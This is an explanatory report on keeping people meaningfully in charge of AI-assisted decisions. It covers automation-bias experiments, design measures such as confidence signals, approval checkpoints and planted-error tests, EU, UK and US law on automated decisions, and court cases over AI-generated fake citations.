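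Even when asking the buyer for an answer first works, she has to compare all five quotes herself, so the company loses much of the time it bought the tool to save. She might also pick a supplier at random to reveal the recommendation. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often found the designs that most reduced over-reliance frustrating or cumbersome. However, Schlicker and colleagues point out that regular independent assessments may help people keep their skills. A company worried about losing those skills could count some of the extra time as training.

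### Confidence signals

A confidence signal shows the reviewer which recommendations to check, so she can accept the rest quickly. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Because a model's own confidence is often poorly calibrated, they asked several models to rate each recommendation. They randomly assigned 72 physicians to diagnose six written cases with or without the signal. All could read advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained a deliberate, serious error in three of the cases.

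Physicians in the treatment group saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured light for each case. According to Lahore University of Management Sciences' registry entry for the trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the advice, and the average rating set the colour. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if the usual accuracy were 80%, ratings of 90%, 70% and 65% would average 75% and turn the light red.

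Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging because the signals are quick to read and leave the decision to the physician. However, the 7.6 points are an average across cases with sound and flawed advice, so they do not measure over-reliance. Physicians also saw the usual accuracy and the light together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. In the heart-sound experiment, an accuracy figure may have encouraged people to defer.

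The other models may also have found these errors unusually easy to detect, because Qazi and colleagues inserted them into the advice. Models tend to share the errors they make on their own, as they did in Sánchez's financial test. When all three raters make the same mistake, the light may turn green and make the reviewer less careful.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 purchase recommendations are wrong. Without a signal, a buyer catches 40% of the errors, or 20. With a signal that flags some recommendations in red, she checks those thoroughly and accepts the rest. If the signal flags 35 of the errors, she catches up to 35. If it flags only 15, she catches at most 15, fewer than she caught without the signal. A signal that replaces her other checks must therefore flag a larger share of the errors than she would catch without it. A company can test this on past orders.

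### Explanations

Explanations should help a reviewer spot bad reasoning, but they can also make a tool seem more competent. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues studied this in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (*Decision Support Systems*, 2026). They asked 200 people online to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI. The AI was a non-generative model, and the researchers had altered its inputs so that it was right only half the time.

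On average, participants gave up 1.0 right answers because of wrong advice and corrected 0.6 wrong answers because of right advice, so the AI made them slightly worse. Those who felt they understood how the AI reached its answers were more likely to switch to a wrong one. This relationship had two opposing parts, measured in standard deviations:

| Part of the relationship | Link with switching to wrong answers |
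|---|---|
| Feeling of understanding, apart from trust and responsibility | −0.26 |
| Through greater trust in the AI's competence | +0.21 |
| Through holding the AI more responsible for the outcome | +0.22 |
| Total | +0.17 |

People who felt they understood the AI were better at resisting wrong advice in one respect, but their greater trust in it and their tendency to hold it responsible outweighed this advantage. That tendency matters for accountability because a buyer who feels that a bad order would be the tool's fault has less reason to check the order.

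The study by Matschak and colleagues does not show that explanations themselves caused over-reliance. The correlation between seeing explanations and switching to wrong answers was only 0.105, which is not statistically significant with 200 people. The researchers randomised who saw explanations, but they measured the feeling of understanding in a survey after the task, so people who had followed the AI may have justified their choice by describing the AI as clear.

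There is also evidence that explanations can help. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) explains such results by suggesting that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, so a reviewer is more likely to check when checking is easier. Cognitive forcing also changes the effort involved, by making quick acceptance harder.

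An explanation that points to the page with Birch's discount is therefore more useful than general praise of Ardent, because the buyer can check it in a minute. But the reference helps only if she opens it, since physicians also accepted wrong answers more often when the answers came with citations. Showing the relevant passage on the same screen would at least remove one reason for not reading it.

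Another option is to show only part of the answer, on the theory that people will work out the rest. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but worked less well than complete solutions. Showing less may also leave people with less evidence that something is wrong.

### Dividing the work

A person can sometimes do more good by reviewing fewer decisions. Take the fairly good reviewer from the earlier calculation, who rejects 5% of right recommendations and accepts 60% of wrong ones. She made a tool with 95% accuracy worse. Now suppose the tool is right for 80% of orders from new suppliers but 98.75% of orders from familiar ones, and one order in five is from a new supplier:

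| Who reviews 2,000 orders | Right, new suppliers (400) | Right, familiar suppliers (1,600) | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 320 | 1,580 | 95% |
| The buyer reviews everything | 336 | 1,509 | 92.25% |
| The buyer reviews only new suppliers | 336 | 1,580 | 95.8% |

Her skill hasn't changed, but she now improves on the tool. She also has five times as long for each review, which should help her catch more errors. This fits the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task.

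The hard part is knowing in advance where the tool is weak. Everett and colleagues cite a non-generative system for detecting breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Wilder and colleagues studied where pathologists tended to go wrong and trained the model to be strongest there. The model also learned when to leave a case to a pathologist. A purchasing department would need its own records of which recommendations turned out wrong, broken down by type of order.

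Dividing the work also has disadvantages. In the example, 20 wrong orders from familiar suppliers go through unchecked, and that number could rise quickly if a familiar supplier changes its prices or the database breaks. The buyer would also stop practising on easy orders, and Bainbridge warned that losing such practice leaves people less prepared for difficult cases. Sending her a random sample of familiar orders would give her some practice and could reveal new problems, though she would wrongly change a few good recommendations.

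### Approval at chosen points

In an analysis with several steps, a reviewer who sees only the final recommendation may be too late to change the choices that produced it. An organisation can instead require approval at the few steps that matter most. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested this with AI agents that carried out whole social-science studies. In one version, the agents worked without human approval. In the other, a person had to approve the research question, the method for separating cause from coincidence, and the decision to publish, and fixed code handled the data and statistics instead of code written by the model.

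Serious failures, such as invented references or conclusions that did not match the results, occurred in 72 of 100 studies without these controls and 16 of 100 with them. The main comparison changed the approvals and the code together, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the approvals alone. A further 80 runs suggested that each helped independently. Even with the controls, experts judged that 35% of studies lacked a credible method for establishing cause. The researchers did not measure how long approvers spent or whether different approvers would have agreed, so the result may depend on careful approvers.

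The timing of the approvals is valuable in itself, since a reviewer who must approve a method before seeing the results cannot choose it because she likes the answer. In Anthropic's trial with the farming cooperative, the board could have decided how to weight large and small farms before the analyst and the agent calculated anything. *AI Watchdog* cites a related design that improved users' ability to check and steer data analysis by breaking it into subgoals and assumptions they could edit.

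The supplier tool could ask the buyer for approval twice. Before comparing prices, it could show her the suppliers it had found and the rules for excluding any of them. She might notice that Dunmore was missing, or know that Esk had renewed its certificate. She would then approve the order itself. Both approvals would take time, but the earlier one would let her correct problems that even a careful check of Ardent's price would not reveal.

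More approvals are not always better, as developers who click through hundreds of requests show. In Zhu and colleagues' mathematical model, approval at a particular step is worth having only if

χ × n × A > Z

where n is the number of alternatives the AI generates, A is how productive the reviewer's effort is at that step, Z is how productive it would be in general supervision, and χ is higher when the alternatives are similar in quality. If the step offers few alternatives and approval achieves little, the model recommends skipping it. Nobody has measured these quantities for a purchasing department, so the formula is a way to think about the choice rather than a calculator for it.

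Mitchell and colleagues also recommend adding friction at strategic points, training reviewers to recognise fatigue and rotating them. Rotation gives people a rest, but a buyer who moves to different suppliers every month may never learn that Ardent tends to deliver late. Buyers could instead stay with the same group of suppliers and alternate between reviewing recommendations and comparing quotes by hand, which might preserve both their attention and their knowledge.

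### Testing reviewers with planted errors

These designs don't measure whether an organisation's own reviewers catch errors, but the organisation can test this by planting some, as researchers did in the mammography and ChatGPT experiments. A purchasing department might alter 40 of its 2,000 annual recommendations, for example by basing them on last year's contract or leaving out a discount. Someone must keep a list of the altered recommendations and, if a buyer approves one, stop it before the order goes out.

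Suppose buyers catch 26 of the 40. The catch rate is 26/40 = 65%, which makes the over-reliance rate 35%. With so few errors, chance matters a lot. The standard error is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 40) ≈ 0.075

so an approximate 95% confidence interval is 65% ± 15 points, or 50% to 80%. If the tool makes 100 real errors a year and buyers catch them at the same rate, about 35 will get through, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 50. Narrowing the interval to ± 5 points would take about 350 planted errors.

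The company should therefore be slow to rank its staff on such tests. If one buyer catches 26 of 40 errors and another catches 30, the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 10 points. If the 40 errors are spread over several buyers who differ in skill, the interval for the team's catch rate is wider than the formula gives, because the result depends partly on which buyers received the errors.

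The company also needs two comparisons to interpret a catch rate. It must count how many correct recommendations a buyer rejects, because a buyer who rejects 65% of all recommendations at random will catch about 26 of the 40 errors. It should also give some buyers the same orders without a recommendation. In the experiment by Cusacovich and colleagues, doctors' diagnoses often matched the AI's errors even when the doctors could not see its suggestions. If buyers miss the same discount without a recommendation, the problem is not over-reliance, and a warning light may not fix it.

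The planted errors must also resemble real ones. Almost anyone will notice a price of €41 instead of €4.10, so a test full of such errors will overstate how reliable the review is. Omissions are harder to plant than wrong figures but at least as important. The company could remove a supplier's quote from the recommendation and see whether the buyer asks about it.

Planting errors may help buyers stay alert, because they see mistakes more often and know that the next one could be a test. It could also make them distrust good advice or resent the tests as traps. Experiments lasting about an hour cannot show which effect would be stronger over a year. A company can reduce the resentment by telling staff about the tests in advance and using the results to improve the tool and the workload before blaming anyone.

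### Monitoring many decisions

An individual reviewer sees only a small share of a tool's decisions and may never learn which were wrong. Schlicker and colleagues argue that the organisations that build and use a tool are better placed to detect a malfunction, because they can track its output across many cases. But the simplest check, whether the tool still recommends each answer about as often as before, can miss a malfunction. In the four blocks of the heart-sound experiment, the advice was "abnormal" for 6, 7, 6 and 5 of the ten sounds. The last block would have passed this check, even though the advice in it was wrong every time.

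The rate at which reviewers disagree with a tool can also be misleading. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, a tool that assesses whether prisoners in Catalonia are likely to reoffend. Officials see its assessment before they confirm or change it. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures do not show how many assessments were wrong, because the 18% covers only high-risk ratings and a high-risk prisoner may not reoffend. But if officials tend to confirm whatever the tool shows them, an agreement rate of almost 97% is not evidence that it is accurate.

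Answers given before the recommendation appears are much better for monitoring the tool. Suppose doctors working alone are right about 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent of the tool's. If the tool is 90% accurate, they would disagree with it on 30% of heart sounds. If its accuracy fell to 60%, they would disagree on 45%, and if it fell to zero, on 75%. One doctor might blame herself for a run of disagreements, but a hospital that saw the same rise among all its doctors would have good reason to check the tool.

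A purchasing department that places 2,000 orders a year could hide the tool's recommendation on a random tenth of them until the buyer had chosen. The resulting 200 independent choices a year would be enough to notice a rise from 30% to 45% in how often buyers disagreed with the tool, though perhaps not until months after it began to fail. Disagreement alone would not show who was right, so someone would still have to check the contracts and delivery records to see which supplier had been the better choice.

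## Who answers for the decision in law and inside the organisation

If the buyer approves Ardent and her company overpays by €12,000, she answers to her manager. Laws on automated decisions don't apply, because they mostly protect individuals and here only the company loses money. But if an analyst cancels a customer's card on a tool's advice, the customer may have a right to an explanation or to a review by a person. That right can depend on whether the analyst or the software made the decision.

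### When advice counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

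The word "solely" seems to exclude decision support, where a person makes the final choice. The CJEU, the EU's highest court, considered this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a German case involving the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA sells lenders a score that estimates how likely someone is to repay, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions.

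The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this arrangement. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender would not have the information to explain it. The CJEU closed the gap by ruling that the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU reasoned, in a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, that companies could otherwise circumvent Article 22 by treating the score as mere preparation. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling rests on the factual finding that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

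Under this ruling, the test is how lenders use the score, not who signs the letter. But the share of low scores that end in refusal is an acceptance rate, and like any other acceptance rate, it doesn't show whether staff checked the score. Suppose two lenders each receive 1,000 applications with low scores and refuse 960 of them. At one, staff read every file and usually find that the score was right. At the other, staff click through the refusals without reading the files. The CJEU did not have to say whether it would treat the two lenders differently. The first would have a much better argument if it could show what its staff had read.

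The court's reasoning does not depend on the type of software. Although SCHUFA's score did not come from a generative model, a language model's advice to decline a loan could probably count as a decision too if the lender nearly always followed it. Summaries are a harder case, because a summary can influence an analyst by leaving out a payment but contains no score or verdict for her to draw on. An organisation that uses summaries could therefore fall outside the ruling even if the tool had shaped most of the decision.

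*TechDispatch #2/2025* (EDPS, 2025), a paper by the EU's data protection supervisor, recommends a more cautious approach, in which an organisation presumes that a process is automated, and protects people accordingly, where staff rely heavily on a tool's recommendations. One of its examples is a tool, also non-generative, that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final decision but often followed the rating. The paper is advice on good practice and expressly offers no legal interpretation, so a company can't rely on it to settle what Article 22 covers.

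### What the organisation has to explain

In a second case, an Austrian operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She wanted to know how the check had worked. In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

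Under the judgment, the explanation has to cover "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted by the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen. A general brochure about credit scoring would not be enough. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, adds that she must be able to tell which of her personal data went into the decision. A company can object that this would reveal a trade secret, but it cannot settle the matter itself and must inform an authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

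This is difficult for a lender that uses a language model, because the model's written reasons may leave out something that influenced the answer. The judgment also suggests explaining a decision by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. A lender can do this without knowing how the model computed its answer. Suppose it runs a refused application 50 times with the applicant's real income of €2,000 a month and 50 times with an income of €2,300. If the tool recommends refusal 47 times in the first set and 9 times in the second, the lender can tell her that income made a large difference. It should also vary her other data, since several items may matter together. The test is informative about her case only if the lender still has the model, prompt and documents it used for the decision.

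These rules could change. In 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to digital law, including the GDPR, and its original proposal reworded Article 22. The EU's member states agreed their position on the package in October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

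### Oversight duties in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act covers decision support more directly, because its oversight rules for "high-risk" systems, the only systems they cover, apply even when a person makes the final choice. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as software that sorts CVs for recruitment and credit scoring that can deny people a loan. It does not list tools that compare quotes for rubber seals.

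Some duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and others on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can do so effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article names automation bias as a concern, particularly for systems that give recommendations to people who then decide, but it requires only that reviewers be able to "remain aware" of the tendency. The results for the trained physicians in Pakistan suggest that awareness may not be enough. The article requires two people to verify a result separately only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, with some exceptions.

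The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer of a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them, so a lender can't avoid this duty by having an analyst approve each refusal. Employers must also inform workers before using a high-risk system on them.

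Article 26 does not mention review time. A reviewer could be competent, trained and authorised to refuse, yet have ten seconds for each application. "Necessary support" can reasonably include enough time, but a deployer that wants to cut costs may read it more narrowly.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July:

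| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, covering quality management at companies that provide AI systems.

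The rules will apply to systems already in use before these dates only if their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A bank that installs a credit tool in November 2027 and does not change it might therefore never have to meet the oversight duties for it. That is less likely if the tool uses a language model, because providers replace these models often, but the regulation does not make clear whether replacing the model behind the same interface counts as a significant change in design.

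The July regulation weakened a duty that already applies to all deployers. Organisations used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. Now they only have to take measures to support that understanding, and a short course might be enough.

### Tests in Britain and the United States

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Pressing a button is not enough to count as meaningful, but the word leaves open how much more a person has to do. The Act also made it easier to automate important decisions, provided people can get information, object and ask for a person to intervene. It kept tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

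California's privacy regulator was more specific in rules it completed in 2025. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An analyst who sees a recommendation to cancel a card but cannot open the payment record would not meet the second condition. Businesses that already use automated tools for significant decisions, such as lending and hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Colorado passed a broader law on AI in such decisions in 2024, but legislators postponed its start in 2025.

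Under a 2016 US law, software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) previously expected exempt software to offer a list of options. In guidance issued in January 2026, it said that it generally does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets the other conditions.

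The FDA's test and the CJEU's can lead to opposite conclusions about the same tool. The FDA looks at what the software allows a professional to review, while the CJEU looked at what the lender did with the score. A tool that displays every source could pass the FDA's test even if busy users never open the sources and almost always follow its advice, because passing shows only that review is possible. The FDA's test concerns the safety of a product, while the CJEU's concerns a person's rights.

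### Who has paid for mistakes

Courts have punished lawyers under existing rules for relying on generative models. In Mata v. Avianca, a claim against an airline, two New York lawyers submitted fake court decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and received the answer that it was. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper, but that existing rules made lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings.

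Courts have since penalised lawyers who never used the tool. In Johnson v. Dunn, a 2025 case in Alabama, one lawyer added invented citations from ChatGPT to filings, and two colleagues put their names to the filings without checking them. The judge considered fines too weak a deterrent, so she publicly reprimanded all three and removed them from the case. The two colleagues were in much the same position as a manager who approves a report that someone else wrote with a language model.

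Deloitte's Australian firm agreed in 2025 to repay the last instalment of a government contract worth about A$440,000 after a similar error. Its report, a review of a system that automatically penalises welfare recipients, contained invented references and an invented quotation from a judgment. A university researcher noticed them. Deloitte then issued a corrected version in which it disclosed that it had used a language model and said that the findings and recommendations had not changed. Even if that is true, the original report was not worth the full price, because the government had paid for research it could check and some of the sources did not exist.

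In all three cases, the people or firm that put their name to the work bore the consequences, and the company that made the model paid nothing. The errors were easy to prove because anyone could search for the citations. A wrong loan decision is usually harder to prove, because a bad recommendation may look reasonable and nobody knows whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

Cases in lending and hiring have mostly involved systems that are not generative. In July 2025 Earnest Operations, a student lender, agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the attorney general of Massachusetts that it had failed to test its lending models for unfair effects on Black and Hispanic applicants, among others. A reviewer looking at one application could hardly have seen such an effect, because it shows up only across many applications. The duty to look for it therefore has to belong to the organisation.

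Mobley v. Workday tests whether the provider can be liable too. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and says that its screening discriminated against him. Workday argued that the employers made the decisions. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, since they had allegedly given it part of the job of rejecting candidates. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated, but it means that a provider cannot count on avoiding a lawsuit just because its customer makes the final decision.

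### A named owner with the power to change the tool

Inside an organisation, people often disagree about who should answer for a tool's mistakes. Gaetano (2026), in *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?*, reports that studies give a wide range of answers, including the technology chief, the vendor and the board. It is better to settle the matter before the tool is in use, and to base it on who can control what. In the purchasing case, several people could have prevented a bad order:

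| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| Dunmore's quote never reached the tool | Whoever connected the data sources |
| The tool excluded Esk because of an old certificate date | The head of purchasing, who set the rule |
| The buyer knew about Ardent's late deliveries and approved it anyway | The buyer |
| A new version of the model began to ignore delivery records | The provider, or whoever should have tested the update |

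If the company blames the buyer for all four, it punishes her for rules she may never have seen, and the people who can fix them have little reason to do so. If it blames "the system", nobody has a reason to fix anything. The company could instead name one owner for the tool, who answers for its data, prompt and testing and can switch it off. The buyer would then answer only for what she did with the information and time she had. The company still answers to customers and courts for the whole.

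A job title is weak evidence that anyone has this power. An article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, notes that teams often assume an organisational chart is enough. It says that to show oversight exists, a company needs a named reviewer, a statement of what she may decide and which events require her to step in, a way to escalate problems, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

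### Authority and time to refuse

Even a reviewer with written authority to override a system may harm her career by using it. The EDPS describes software that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override the result, but they had too much work and little guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A report that listed only the advisers' formal powers would have made the system look well supervised.

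Targets can have the same effect. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when the two did not match. The EDPS reports that staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review because managers rewarded volume over accuracy. Neither the Polish nor the Australian system was generative, but a language model would not have removed the problem, which lay in the instructions to staff.

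A reviewer who is free to refuse a recommendation may do so for the wrong reasons. The EDPS cites experiments by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fairer recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests first. An employer that expects reviewers to correct discrimination therefore has to tell them it is part of their job, and accept fair decisions that cost the company money.

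Paperwork can discourage reviewers from overriding the system's advice even if no manager does. Many organisations want a written reason for every override, which is useful when someone later asks why the reviewer departed from the advice. But if an analyst has five minutes per account and needs ten to justify an override, each override uses up the time for two other accounts, while accepting the advice takes one click. The company could limit the reason to a sentence and also ask for one on a random sample of acceptances. This would narrow the difference in effort between overriding and accepting, and the reasons for accepting would show whether the analyst had looked at anything beyond the recommendation.

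### Records that can explain a decision later

Darapaneni and colleagues propose keeping an unbroken record of the source data, retrieval, recommendation, decision, action and its effects, with a separate entry whenever one AI agent hands work to another. For the order of seals, the record would include the quotes the tool found, the advice as the buyer saw it, her decision, her reason and what happened to the deliveries afterwards.

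The company has to store the advice when the model produces it. If the company asks a year later why the model recommended Ardent, it will get a new answer, possibly from a different model, generated with no record of the original case. That answer may be sensible, but it is not evidence of what the buyer read. The time she had the page open is also worth recording, but the company should interpret it with care. Eight seconds on a 40-page file suggests that she did not read it, but eight minutes does not show that she did, because she may have been away from her desk.

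Organisations face a difficult choice about how long to keep the records. Article 26 will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. But a lender that deleted its logs after six months could not reconstruct a loan refusal from January if the applicant complained in September. The GDPR also limits how long an organisation may hold personal data, so the lender cannot keep everything for ever. A sensible policy would keep the records at least until the time for complaints and lawsuits has passed, and restrict access more tightly after the first few months.

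### Why the evidence is often somewhere else

The organisation that has to explain a decision often does not hold the evidence for it, as Jankov and Piernot argue in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026). The tool may come from a software company that rents computing from a cloud provider and a model from another company, and each holds part of the record. Customers' systems often log the AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the versions, documents and settings that shaped the result.

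This gets worse with every company in the chain. If four companies each keep their part of a record 90% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, the full record will survive in only about 66% of cases (0.9⁴). Each company could reasonably think its own record-keeping was good.

The SCHUFA ruling dealt with a simpler version of this problem. The credit agency held both the data and the formula, so the court could place the duty to explain on the agency, which had the evidence. With a language model, the bank usually decides what data to use and why, and the model's provider may process it only on the bank's behalf. The duty would then normally stay with the bank, even though it can't inspect the model. If the provider has retired the version the bank used, the bank also can't rerun the application with a different income to see how the result would have changed.

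The AI Act does not fully solve this. The deployer has to keep only the logs under its control, so a bank whose vendor holds all the logs has little to keep. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its own suppliers on the information and technical access it needs, and the July 2026 regulation added this duty to those whose breach can lead to fines. But the bank is not a party to that agreement. The Act also provides for free model contract terms, but these are voluntary, and its duties to share information do not override trade secrets, as the copy of the law in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

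An organisation can also take on more duties than it expected. If it buys a general-purpose assistant and sets it up to rank job applicants, it may become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. It would then have to meet design and documentation requirements for a model it did not build. A manager could cause this with a few lines of instructions, without signing a new contract or writing any code.

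The deployer therefore has to obtain much of the evidence by contract. The contract should let it export the full log of each decision, stay on a fixed version for a stated period, and get notice before the model or the vendor's prompt changes. It should also set a deadline for the vendor to answer questions about a contested case. Under the GDPR an organisation normally has one month to answer a person's request for information about their data, so the vendor's deadline should be shorter than that. The contract should also set out who pays if the tool causes a loss. Such a clause can shift the cost to the vendor, but the customer whose card stopped working can still complain to the lender.

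A small company will rarely get all this from a large provider. But for each important decision, the company can save its own copy of the documents, the question and the advice, and have the reviewer write down the facts she relied on. If the buyer noted that Calder had never been late and that Birch had just changed its haulier, the company can use its own delivery records to defend her choice, whatever has happened to the model since.

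## Arguments for and against leaving the decision with a person

The buyer's note about Calder and Birch would help her company defend her choice, but the company could instead have let the tool place the order and checked a sample of orders afterwards. In November 2026, AI company leaders argued publicly over the broader question of whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, as Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*. Ordinary decisions raise narrower questions, and there is evidence on some of them.

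### What a person can add

The usual argument for leaving the decision with a person is that she will catch the tool's errors. Every tool makes some, so the argument holds if she recognises enough of them and rarely overturns correct advice. People's ability to do both varies too much between tasks to take for granted. People improved on a language model's stock orders, but across many experiments, people using generative AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Results with older software were also mixed. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reports that London police judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were. It also cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many errors in a tool that scores the risk to children.

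A reviewer may also get worse at catching errors over time. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research, in which people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers and then missed even obvious errors. An organisation that tests its reviewers only when it introduces a tool may therefore overestimate how well they will do a year later.

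A second argument is that people weigh values and exceptions that no record contains. A salesman may have the worst figures in his team because he spent three months training recruits, and his manager knows this, but the sales database doesn't record it. The argument holds only if the manager knows such things, or can find them out, and gives them proper weight. Toma and Yusupov (2026) make a medical version of the argument in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, using the example of software that flags 95% of patients who have pneumonia and clears 90% of those who don't. These figures cannot show whether a particular flagged patient has pneumonia, and Toma and Yusupov conclude that deciding this requires clinical judgement.

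If one patient in ten has pneumonia, about half of the flagged patients don't have it, so someone needs to look further. But a doctor's judgement is also uncertain and based on past patients. She adds most when she learns something new, for instance by examining the patient.

A person who knows facts the system lacks may still neglect them. Green cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other factors in simulated court decisions. Discretion also lets people weigh factors they should ignore. In several studies he cites, American judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

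People who bear the consequences of a decision have a reason to take care over it, and software has none. The weak point in this argument is that people take most care to avoid whatever their employer punishes. Suppose a reviewer believes there is a probability *q* that the tool is wrong. Accepting a wrong recommendation costs her *A* in blame, and overriding a right one costs her *B*. If she cares only about blame, and there are just two options, she will override when

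q × A > (1 − q) × B, or q > B / (A + B)

If wrongly overriding the tool and wrongly following it are equally bad for the person deciding, she overrides whenever she thinks the tool is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong override is four times as bad for her, she waits until she is 80% sure the tool is wrong. American judges may face the opposite pressure, to override. Green cites evidence that they frequently override recommendations to release defendants before trial. One possible reason is that a crime by a released defendant makes the news, while nobody can tell which detained defendants would have stayed out of trouble.

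The last benefit is that people's judgments vary. Suppose 20 lenders each have a one-in-ten chance of wrongly refusing a loan to someone who recently arrived from abroad. If they decide independently, about two will refuse a given newcomer, and she can borrow from one of the others. If they all use the same model, there is a one-in-ten chance that every lender refuses her, even though the average number of refusals is still two. Even mediocre human reviewers would help when the model is wrong. If each accepts 60% of wrong refusals, about eight of the 20 lenders would reverse the model's decision.

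That calculation only works if the reviewers make different mistakes. They won't if the model gives them all a summary that omits the same payment. Analysts in Anthropic's trial followed a coin flip, which suggests that one persuasive tool can remove much of the variety in their judgments. Variety also has a drawback, because two applicants with identical files may get different answers. Green describes this as a standing dilemma for officials, who must follow rules to treat everyone alike but also respond to each person's circumstances.

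### Somebody has to answer

The IBM line about computers and accountability would apply even to a computer that never made a mistake. Its premises are that somebody must answer for a harmful decision and that software can't. It follows that a person or organisation must answer for the decision, but not that a person must approve it. For example, a shop is responsible for its automatic doors even though no employee operates them.

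The argument needs another premise to show that a person must approve each decision, namely that only someone who considered the case can properly give the reasons for the decision. This premise is plausible for a dismissal but not for a routine purchase such as printer paper, because a dismissed employee can fairly expect to hear from someone who could have decided otherwise.

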